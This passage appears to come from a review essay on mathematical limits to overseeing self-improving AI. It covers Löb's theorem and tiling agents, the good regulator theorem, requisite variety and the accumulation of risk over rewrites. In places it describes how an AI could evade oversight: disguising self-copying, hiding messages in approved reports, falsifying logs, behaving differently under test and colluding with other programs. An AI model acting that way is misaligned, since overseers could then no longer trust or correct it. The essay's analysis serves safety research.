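An AI can get around the obstacle for a limited number of rewrites by giving each successor a weaker theory than its own. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. An AI that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. But a system that is meant to improve itself would be able to prove less after each rewrite, and after 100 rewrites it would be back at T and have to stop.

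*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two better constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Both are endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a level fixed at the start. The obstacle therefore does not entirely rule out provable self-modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests restricting the successor to thinking, while the original agent keeps control of the actions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean making some parts of its code off limits. The machine could then get better at finding proofs without changing the part that decides whether to act on them.

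### Who the obstacle binds

Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove about its own methods, so the AI runs into this limit before the engineers do. An engineer who is convinced that T is sound can reason in the stronger theory T₁ and approve a successor that uses T, without vouching for her own reasoning. But she cannot prove in T₁ that T₁ is sound, so at some point she has to accept her principles without a proof. An AI judging its successors is in the same position, and greater intelligence does not help, because the theorem applies to every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic.

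If anything, this counts against the idea that a self-improving AI can outpace its overseers by proving its rewrites safe when they cannot. An AI that required such proofs might need people to supply the principles it cannot justify itself. An AI that accepted rewrites after ordinary testing would avoid the obstacle, and people can test rewrites too.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make a related case for human judgement. They start from Alan Turing's work on sequences of theories T, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. Adding the next axiom is mechanical, but the sequences can continue past every finite stage, and no machine can always tell which continuations are valid. Li and colleagues conclude that a rule-following system needs input from outside. They also use the halting problem, much as Alfonseca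 and colleagues do, to prove that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will keep a fixed goal forever. They infer that checks must continue while the system is running.

Their recommendation is sensible, but Turing's result does not show that people can do what machines cannot. It rules out a mechanical method that is always right, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians are always right about such continuations either. Li and colleagues also give a non-mathematical reason for keeping people involved, which is their strongest. They argue that if an AI system is meant to serve human purposes, then people or their institutions must have the authority to set and revise its goals.

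Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no computable procedure, including one the AI runs on itself, can soundly and completely certify that a system is generally intelligent. He concludes that recursive self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on the system to certify its own generality. But a system does not need such a certificate to improve. A Gödel machine, for example, only has to prove that a particular change is beneficial, and it can skip any change for which it finds no proof.

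### Progress since 2013

One line of research studies agents that reason with probabilities rather than certainties. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents, although he did not show that they tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch theorems that begin to fill this gap. Their agents maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation would arise.

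Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy is a complete list of responses to possible observations. They assume the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another policy that behaves the same way without modifying anything. In a fair world, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

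Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that has fixed all its responses in advance never has to trust a later version whose choices it cannot predict. They also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would gain if it could rewrite itself to press green both times. To prove that this agent tiles, Demski and colleagues assume that such failures do not occur. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

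These theorems fall far short of guaranteeing safety. They address whether an agent has reason to change itself, so an agent with harmful goals would keep them just as an agent with good goals would. They also leave out the usual reason for self-improvement, thinking faster or better, because they assume agents find the best option without using any time or computing power. An AI with limited computing power might still have good reason to rewrite itself in a world that is fair in this sense.

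Logical induction is another way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. As Levine explains, a logical inductor treats each mathematical sentence as a stock and gives it a daily price, which works like a probability, while a slow process proves more theorems. The prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing time and limited losses can make unlimited profits. An agent that reasons this way could be 95% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without a proof. But nobody has turned this into a general solution. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, which collects work on the subject, includes an article with a title to the effect that tiling is hard for logical inductors.

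Logicians have also looked for systems in which the obstacle does not arise. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. Logics of knowledge, for instance, include the axiom that if an agent knows φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem then implies that every φ is provable, including false ones. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the problem and still give a reasonable account of human knowledge and belief.

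The obstacle remains for real systems, which cannot search for proofs forever, because the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ[k] be a statement that depends on a number k, and suppose that a theory can prove, for all large enough k, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then, for all k above some value, φ[k] does have such a proof. Critch's derivation relied on several assumptions about how efficiently a theory can reason about its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of them with a theorem.

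The same mathematics can also create trust. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which plays a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ has a proof, each copy will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ is true. This implication is provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable too.

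A version of FairBot that considers only proofs of length at most k also cooperates with itself if k is large enough, but how large k must be is an open problem. Levine points out that programs able to read each other's code might also use such reasoning to collude against the people they work for. So proofs that let AI systems rely on each other are useful to an overseer only if they prove the property the overseer needs.

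### A proposed threshold for introspection

Most results on self-modification do not include a capability threshold. Zhang and colleagues do propose one, modeled on John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below a certain "critical size" can only build machines simpler than itself, but that above this size it can build machines at least as complex as itself, and the process can become explosive.

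Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that it depends on introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operation and find what to change. Below the threshold, improvements would be partial, depend on outside help, or degrade over time. They report that having a language model criticise and revise its own answers usually stops helping after a few rounds. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because there is no evidence that a model can obtain and modify a complete description of itself.

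The mathematical part of their paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that contains its own description and simulates itself. They prove that it is undecidable in general whether a modification is an improvement, and that their construction is equivalent to the Gödel machine in a technical sense. But they present the threshold as a hypothesis based on an analogy. They have no measure of complexity for language models, so they give no number that a system could be shown to exceed.

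Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns when a system can keep improving without help, and oversight could still be possible above that point. Recursive self-improvement may also begin below it. A research organisation where engineers and AI agents work together already has a description of the AI, namely its code and parameters, and can build a better version without any single model having that description. Programs that contain their own descriptions can be written in any ordinary programming language, so the formal construction does not distinguish highly capable systems from other programs.

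### Whether the new version waits for review

The proofs and checks discussed above take time, which Gumbau Mezquita treats as a separate source of risk. He calls a system's operation "unstalled" if each new version starts producing outputs before the verifier has finished checking it. His Proposition 2 states that in unstalled operation, the new version always acts without a verdict for some interval. He calls this interval inevitable and supports the claim with results on how hard verification can be.

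Those results are not needed, since any check takes some time. The interval is inevitable only because the definition of unstalled operation already includes it. If the new version does not run until the review is over, there is no such interval, however long the review takes. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that the interval is at least as long as the review, but that holds only if the new version starts running no later than the review begins. If it starts halfway through the review, the interval is half as long as the review.

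He accepts that waiting removes this risk, but he describes it as halting the system, which makes it less available. Engineers can instead keep the approved version running while they examine its successor, just as a hospital keeps using its present software while technicians test an update. Users then only have to wait longer for the improvement. Competition may still lead developers to skip the wait, and a system with weak access controls might start its successor without permission, but Proposition 2 does not show that either must happen.

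## The good regulator theorem and other limits from control theory

A review before each rewrite helps only if the reviewers understand enough about the system to make the right decision. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot understand a superintelligence well enough, and one of his reasons comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine or process within bounds. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that making a model is a necessary part of regulation. A regulator is whatever chooses responses to disturbances so as to keep outcomes within bounds, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller. Yampolskiy's inference runs as follows:

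1. A good regulator of a system must have a model of that system.
2. People cannot have a model of a superintelligence, because its thinking is beyond them.
3. People therefore cannot control a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows only if "model" means the same thing in the first two steps.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three main variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a flying pheasant. The bird and the gun are the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

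They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely, and 4 bits when sixteen are. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator chooses R as a function of S, so it always responds to a given state in the same way. The proof is short:

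1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. It could then give one response slightly more often and the other slightly less often, which would make one outcome more probable and the other less.
3. Moving probability towards the likelier outcome lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all.
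4. In each state, then, all the responses that an optimal regulator gives must lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing the entropy.

Conant and Ashby call this function from states to responses a model. They accept that a regulator can switch pointlessly between equivalent responses and be just as successful without being a model, so the "every" in their title is too strong. They also admit that "isomorphism" has about as many definitions as "model", and that a writer could make "practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting the definitions.

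According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, researchers have cited the original paper more than 1,700 times. Many readers have been surprised by how little it proves. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) calls its title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the theorem as correct but trivial. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the original paper's notation and published his own guess at what it was meant to show.

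### A model that leaves out almost everything

Suppose that an AI system can be in one of five states, and its overseers can either let it run or cut its power.

| State of the system | Overseers' response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting English mail | Let it run | No harm |
| Sorting French mail | Let it run | No harm |
| Idle | Let it run | No harm |
| Copying itself to an outside computer | Cut the power | No harm |
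| Deleting its own logs | Cut the power | No harm |

The outcome is always the same, so its entropy is 0 and the overseers are optimal regulators. Their model of the system is the function in the first two columns, which maps five states to two responses and contains nothing about how the system sorts mail or why it would copy itself. Overseers who always cut the power would also be optimal, and their model would be a constant function with no information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed response rule as meaningful evidence that a regulator has a model.

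The theorem therefore supports the first step of Yampolskiy's inference only if a "model" can be as simple as a two-valued function of the system's state. People can easily have a model like that of a superintelligence, so the second step is then false. If "model" means a detailed understanding of how the system thinks, the second step is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove the first. Even researchers who build models of the world for AI systems don't require that much detail. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

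A simple function can still be hard to apply. The overseers in the table have to notice that the system is copying itself, and a capable system might disguise the copying as mail. This is the serious version of Yampolskiy's worry, but Conant and Ashby's theorem does not address it, because their measure of success leaves out how hard it is for the regulator to work out which state the system is in.

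Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety. An AI system that harmed people in all five states would have an outcome entropy of 0 too. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, where a regulator can make the outcome more predictable by doing nothing. Another commenter replies that one can define the outcome variable so that its entropy falls as the expected value of the result rises, but concedes that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't work with an outcome variable defined this way.

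Readers also disagree about whether the theorem covers feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the outcome, the temperature of the room, rather than the weather that disturbs it. In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter concludes that the theorem excludes every controller that senses the variable it controls. Others reply that it applies if you divide time into steps and treat each measurement as part of the next state.

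Conant and Ashby distinguish between regulators that respond to an error and regulators that respond to its cause, and they consider the first kind inferior. A cow's body generates more heat if its blood cools, but the nerves in its skin usually detect cold air first, so the body can respond before the blood cools. Human oversight can work either way. Engineers who read a rewrite before it runs respond to the cause. Operators who watch a running system and stop it when something goes wrong respond to the error, which is too late if the error is irreversible.

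### Requisite variety

Ashby had published a more useful limit in 1956, the law of requisite variety. In his game, one player picks a disturbance, and the other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome for each pair. The law assumes that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

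For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely disturbances and the regulator has 64 responses. It has to use at least one response for 16 or more disturbances, since using each response for only 15 would cover just 960. By the assumption, those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so there are at least 16 outcomes. The disturbances have 10 bits of entropy and the responses have at most 6, so the outcomes have at least 4.

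This counts as failure only if fewer than 16 outcomes are acceptable. If people are content with any of 200 outcomes, the law does not stop the regulator from keeping them all happy. (It doesn't guarantee success either, because the outcomes that the regulator can reach may be the wrong ones.)

The argument against oversight applies the law by treating the AI's possible actions as disturbances and people's possible interventions as responses. An advanced AI has far more possible actions than people have responses, and Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". But the overseers can change each number in this calculation, and they can also make the assumption false.

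The assumption fails whenever one response produces the same outcome for many disturbances. Using a working off switch is such a response, because a system without power does nothing, whatever it was about to do. Refusing a rewrite is another, because all 1,024 possible rewrites lead to the same result if the engineers keep the present version running. The law therefore does not limit people's ability to refuse rewrites, though it might limit their ability to get a different, carefully adjusted benefit from each one.

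Engineers can also reduce the number of disturbances by limiting the system to actions they have already examined. If they allow only 64 actions, 64 responses may be enough to deal with each one separately. The limit will make the system less useful, to a degree that depends on the task.

Overseers can also increase the number of responses. Two reviewers who each have 64 responses have 4,096 combinations between them if they act independently and every combination has a different effect. Ashby observed in 1958 that the limit on a team of n people could be perhaps n times the limit on one person if the team is well organised. Software that filters, sorts and blocks actions adds more responses, and an AI can help with the checking, as "Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system" discusses.

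The law does contain a threshold, since a regulator must fail if the disturbances outnumber its responses by more than a certain ratio. But the threshold depends on the number of possible actions, which measures capability no better than the number of possible mental states does. A chess program can beat every human by choosing among a few dozen legal moves at a time. A more capable system may well find more ways to act, but the law does not determine how quickly that number grows or when it becomes too large for the overseers.

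### When the system picks the disturbances

A capable AI that wanted to escape oversight could look for the action its overseers are least prepared for, unlike a random disturbance such as weather. Suppose the overseers can handle 1,023 of 1,024 possible disturbances. Disturbances chosen at random would defeat them about once in a thousand rounds, but an adversary that knows the one they can't handle would defeat them in the first round. The overseers therefore can't rely on their average success rate, and testing the AI in randomly chosen situations may reveal very little about what it would choose to do.

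This argument works well against a proposal to block a list of known bad actions, because the adversary will look for a bad action that is missing from the list. It is weaker against a list of permitted actions, because a gate that refuses everything else will refuse a new action however ingenious it is. The adversary then has to do harm through a permitted action, for example by hiding a message in an approved report, or get around the gate altogether.

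In Ashby's game, the regulator always sees the disturbance, and the disturbance cannot remove any of the regulator's responses. The game therefore excludes an AI that deceives its overseers or disables the off switch. Whether an AI could do either depends on the design of the gate and on what the AI knows about it. Greater capability probably makes both easier, which is a strong reason for concern, but Ashby's mathematics does not establish a level of capability at which they become possible.

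### Steering a system and keeping it safe

Control theorists define "controllable" more strictly than Yampolskiy's critics usually need to. A system is controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its starting state from its inputs and outputs over a long enough period. Rudolf Kalman introduced both ideas around 1960.

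Neither property is necessary for safety. Consider a system with two variables that change at every step:

x₁(next) = x₁ + u

x₂(next) = a·x₂

The engineers choose u and can see only x₁. Because u never affects x₂, and x₁ carries no information about x₂, the system is neither controllable nor observable. Suppose the system is safe as long as both variables stay between −1 and 1, and both start in this range. If a = 0.5, x₂ halves at every step, so the engineers can keep the system safe forever by setting u to 0. If a = 2 and x₂ starts at 0.001, x₂ passes 1 at the tenth step, and the engineers can neither predict nor prevent this.

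The two cases differ in how the part that people cannot influence behaves when left alone. Overseers can keep a system in a safe region if, from every state in the region, they can choose an input that keeps it there. They don't need to be able to reach every state, and they can succeed even if they cannot tell many of the states apart. So a proof that nobody can steer a superintelligence wherever they like would not show that people cannot keep it within limits.

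The equations in this example are known and fixed, but a rewrite could change *a* from 0.5 to 2. The engineers would have to recheck *a* in every successor or prevent rewrites from changing it.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues start from this more modest aim. They consider an agent, its environment and a "good set" of their combined states, such as all states in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty "regulating set" that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, and as always believing that its goal is satisfied.

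When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with x. After the agent acts and receives a signal, the agent and environment are still in the regulating set, so the belief the observer attributes to the agent in its new state is also true.

This theorem covers every good regulator among deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, because the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, and the observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence, and Virgo and colleagues expect many systems to fall between these two examples. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin every design with a model.

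On this definition, overseers who keep a superintelligence within a safe set have a model of it, even if their only tool is a wall. A proof that overseers cannot have a model must therefore show that no regulating set exists. That means proving directly that oversight fails, so the word "model" adds nothing to the argument.

### How much an overseer has to observe

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2000 that feedback has a limit measured in bits:

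reduction in entropy with feedback ≤ best reduction without observation + information observed.

The left-hand side is how much a controller reduces uncertainty about the system's state. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any fixed action, chosen without observing the state, can achieve from any starting distribution. The second term is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's action, a measure of how much the action depends on the state. Each bit of observation can therefore remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty.

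Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. If a fixed action can remove at most 3 bits and the overseers' responses use 4 bits of information about the system's state, at least 3 bits remain, so the system can still end up in at least 8 different states. This is harmless if all of those states are safe, but if only 4 are, the overseers need better instruments or a more powerful fixed action.

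Shutting a system down is such an action. It takes the system from any state to a single known one, so it removes all 10 bits without any observation. Touchette and Lloyd's limit therefore matters most to people who want to keep a system both running and safe.

The limit concerns the overseer's information about the system, not the system's intelligence. An overseer gains information by reading logs and internal measurements, and has less of it if the system falsifies its logs. A threshold in bits exists once someone specifies the starting uncertainty, the safe states and the available actions. But a system can double its score on every test of reasoning without changing any of these, and a much simpler machine can exceed the threshold if its overseers have no instruments to measure it.

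### When regulation does require a detailed model

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham stated in 1976, shows that some regulators must contain a real model. If a controller keeps its error at exactly zero despite a persistent kind of disturbance, even when the properties of the machine it controls vary slightly, it must reproduce the process that generates the disturbance.

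Suppose a car's cruise control adds one unit of throttle for every kilometre per hour below the chosen speed, and a steady hill calls for three extra units. The car settles 3 km/h too slow, because the controller adds three units only when the error is that large. To remove the error completely, the controller has to keep a running total of past errors. Once the car is back at the chosen speed, this total stays constant, like the slope, and supplies the three units. The controller now has a model of the slope, though not of the engine or the rest of the car.

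If the driver accepts being 5 km/h too slow, the controller without the running total is good enough. Oversight usually has a similarly loose aim, because people want to keep harm below some limit and don't need to hold a system's behaviour to an exact target. Virgo and colleagues write that attempts to generalise Conant and Ashby's theorem often seem to need strong assumptions, such as those behind the internal model principle.

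Wentworth repairs the 1970 theorem by dividing the regulator's information into two parts. The regulator first receives data about the system and must store what it needs in memory. It later receives a second input, which determines the task it must perform using only this memory. Suppose that every difference in what the data reveal about the system would change the best strategy for some possible task, and that the memory contains nothing superfluous. Then the memory must contain exactly what the data reveal about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this line of work to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

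Suppose a doctor studies a scan on Monday, keeps only her notes, and learns on Tuesday what the surgeon wants to know. If the surgeon might ask anything, her notes must contain everything the scan revealed about the patient. If he will ask only whether to operate, a yes or no is enough. Similarly, overseers who only have to approve or refuse a rewrite need to record only their decision. They may still need great expertise to decide correctly, but Wentworth's theorem is about what the memory must contain, not how hard it is to work that out.

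Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that pursue many goals. They consider environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other. A goal has depth n if the agent must complete up to n steps in order. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

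√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose P is the chance that a door opens when the agent pushes it. The experimenter asks the agent to make the door open either at most k times in n pushes or more than k times, and to commit to one option with its first action. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. If the agent is given 100 pushes and switches options at about k = 30, the experimenter can infer that P is about 0.3.

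For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.25 at depth 10 and about 0.07 at depth 101. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, still reveals P to within about 0.07 if it can pursue goals of depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem put no limit on the error, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to pursue deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents cannot fully observe.

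For overseers, the theorem implies that anyone who can steer an AI system through nearly any long sequence of states must have an accurate model of how it changes. This is much closer to the first step of Yampolskiy's inference than Conant and Ashby's theorem is. But a reviewer who only has to keep the system within a set of safe states may be unable to steer it through such sequences, in which case the theorem does not apply to her.

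The theorem may even help with oversight. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model of the world from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The theorem implies that this model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. But the model describes the environment, not the agent's goals. The method also relies on the agent choosing the better bet when asked, and an agent trying to mislead its overseers might not do so.

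Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals of depth 1, which concern only the immediate result of its next action, even when nothing about P can be inferred from its choices. Deeper goals require the agent to have a model of its world. Even a simple agent in a 20-state environment can be past this threshold.

### Landry and Ellen's argument from feedback and selection

Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the LessWrong summary of Yampolskiy's paper, and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that no feedback loop can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. By AGI they mean machinery that learns, operates, maintains itself and produces its own parts without people. They call it safe only if the Earth stays within the narrow range of conditions that human bodies need. Their argument has five main steps:

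1. Control requires a feedback loop that detects the effects of the machinery and corrects the harmful ones.
2. Each component has innumerable physical side effects. Monitoring those of one piece of code takes more code, which has side effects of its own, so the machinery can never track them all.
3. Components vary, and those whose side effects happen to help them survive and multiply become more common.
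4. Artificial components do best under different conditions from people. Computer chips, for example, need no oxygen and tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures.
5. The machinery will therefore gradually change the planet to suit itself, until people can no longer live there. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

The second step is true of every controller, and most controllers work anyway. A thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without tracking the air molecules. The machinery could detect a fall in atmospheric oxygen without following every side effect of every circuit, and changes large enough to kill everyone would show up in measurements of this kind. Ellen himself writes that all control is incomplete, and that the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary. He does not calculate either quantity, and he leaves formal reasoning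 out of his essay for brevity.

In the third step, which is more original, Ellen compares a safety mechanism to an immune system that attacks its host's healthy bacteria. If the mechanism makes components less likely to multiply, components that escape it will spread, and selection will work against the mechanism for as long as it exists. This could happen even if no part of the machinery had the goal of harming anyone.

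The strength of selection depends on how the components reproduce. Bacteria copy themselves and pass their mutations to their descendants. A chip factory makes each chip from a stored design and discards chips that fail inspection, so a defect in one chip doesn't normally pass to the next. Selection could still act on the designs and the factories, but only if nobody compares them with the originals. One critic replied to Ellen that a powerful AI with good aims would foresee the danger, protect its code with error correction and decide for itself what conditions on Earth should be. Ellen answered that this assumes the control he considers impossible, and that error-correcting codes cannot provide that much protection at every level of the machinery. His answer again relies on the second step, and therefore on the idea that adequate control means tracking everything.

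Unlike most of the results in this section, Landry and Ellen's argument has a clear threshold, the point at which machinery no longer needs people. They accept that people can select aircraft to suit human needs, because people build the aircraft. The threshold depends on self-sufficiency, which is different from intelligence. A fairly stupid network of mines, factories and robots would pass it if it could maintain and reproduce itself. A superintelligence would not pass it while it depended on human workers for its electricity and chips.

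## Guarantees short of certainty over many modifications

Landry and Ellen argue that control must fail in the long run, but how long that takes depends on how fast small risks add up. The undecidability theorems rule out only certainty, so they do not settle how fast that happens. By Yudkowsky's standard, which Yampolskiy quotes, an impossibility proof must rule out a knowably low total risk over many rounds of self-modification. It could do this by showing either that the total risk must become large or that people cannot find out that it is small.

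### How small risks add up

If each modification has a 0.1% chance of making the system unsafe, whatever happened before, the chance that n modifications all go well is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90.5% for 100 modifications and 37% for 1,000. The risk could instead fall with each modification. The table compares the constant risk with two such cases, in which the chance of failure at modification t is 0.1% divided by t or by t².

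| Modifications | Total risk at 0.1% each | Total risk at 0.1%/t | Total risk at 0.1%/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.52% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.75% | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Endless | 100% | 100% | 0.16% |

In general, let hₜ be the chance that modification t fails if all the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of never failing is the product of all the terms (1 − hₜ). If no hₜ equals 1, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so the total risk in the last column never exceeds 0.17%.

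The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a system in the middle case is certain to fail eventually. But its total risk reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰⁰ modifications. Yampolskiy's prediction that every safety mechanism will eventually fail could be true of such a system and still have no practical importance.

A limit on total risk also limits the number of modifications. If each modification carries a 0.1% risk, ten use up a limit of 1%. Weak and strong systems reach this threshold after the same number of modifications unless more capable systems have a higher hₜ, which is plausible because their modifications may be harder to understand. Better checking tools could also lower hₜ over time. No theorem establishes how hₜ will change in real systems.

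When failures share a common cause, the total risk need not keep growing with each rewrite. Suppose engineers use the same proof checker for every rewrite, and there is a 0.1% chance that it has a bug that lets bad rewrites through. If it has no bug, it never approves a bad rewrite, so the total risk is at most 0.1%, however many rewrites the engineers approve. Engineers can therefore reduce the total risk a lot by making safety depend on a few components that they can check thoroughly once.

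Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* holds that, with enough investment, institutions based on artificial general intelligence could "with high probability" pursue fixed values faithfully until something outside stops them. Forethought thinks such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. The paper argues that this is feasible but does not predict that it will happen.

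Keeping values fixed is also easier than oversight in one respect, because engineers can repair a corrupted text by comparing copies. If they store three copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority vote can restore the original unless at least two are corrupt, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Comparing copies doesn't help anyone judge a new design. People may also lose the ability to correct an institution that keeps its values fixed.

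### What a stricter review costs

Engineers can always lower the risk by rejecting more rewrites, but they may then reject nearly all the useful ones. Suppose they score one dangerous rewrite and one useful one on a safety test at each step. Each kind's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and useful rewrites score 2 points higher on average.

To approve only 0.1% of dangerous rewrites, the engineers have to set the pass mark 3.1 points above the dangerous average. They then approve about 14% of the useful rewrites. If the risk at step t can be no more than 0.1%/t², they can approve only one dangerous rewrite in ten million at step 100. The pass mark rises to 5.2 points above the dangerous average, and they approve about 0.07% of the useful rewrites. Over an endless series of steps, they would approve on average less than one useful rewrite in total, so the system would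 be safe because it had practically stopped improving.

Better tests can prevent this. The engineers can keep approving half of the useful rewrites if the gap between the two averages grows from 3.1 points at the first step to 5.2 at step 100 and 6.0 at step 1,000. This growth is slow, but nobody knows whether tests of real systems could keep up with it. Requiring a proof of safety also avoids the problem, because a dangerous rewrite has no valid proof, however many rewrites the engineers examine.

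### What tests can establish

If a system fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Engineers who run n tests without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

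Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million tests. At one second per test, that is 35 days on one machine or one day on 35 machines. More machines do not help if the harm takes a month to appear. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means about one failure a day.

Self-modification invalidates the calculation, because the engineers tested the old version and people will use the new one. Unless the engineers can show that a rewrite leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, they have to restart the count from zero.

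Overseers might instead treat each past rewrite as a test of the process that produces rewrites. Suppose that 1,000 rewrites have gone well. Even if rewrites were independent and equally risky, this record would only bound the risk of failure at 0.3% per rewrite, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 is 95%. Someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would put the chance at about 50%. A good record therefore gives little assurance that the next 1,000 rewrites will all go well. In practice the rewrites would not be equally risky, since a new version of the system designs each one.

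The conditions of use can change too. Suppose a mail-sorting system passes three million tests on English and French letters, but 0.1% of the real mail is in Finnish. If the system mishandles every Finnish letter, it fails about a thousand times as often as the tests suggested. A more capable successor will probably face many new conditions, because people will give it work they didn't give the old version. The bound also fails if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the engineers don't recognise some of the failures they see.

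### Systems that pass every check

Gumbau Mezquita shows how a changing system could pass every test and still be unsafe. In his Proposition 1, the possible inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at stage t the engineers test every input from 0 to t. He constructs a sequence in which the system at stage t behaves safely on inputs up to t and unsafely on all larger ones. Every version passes all its tests but would fail on the next input. If an unsafe system never changed, the growing tests would eventually reach an input on which it fails.

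His Theorem 9 generalises the construction to any verifier that examines a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage, chooses those inputs by a rule fixed in advance, and approves any system that behaves correctly on all of them. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that passes every check even though each system is unsafe, meaning that it responds badly to at least one input. The construction makes each system safe on exactly the inputs that the verifier will examine.

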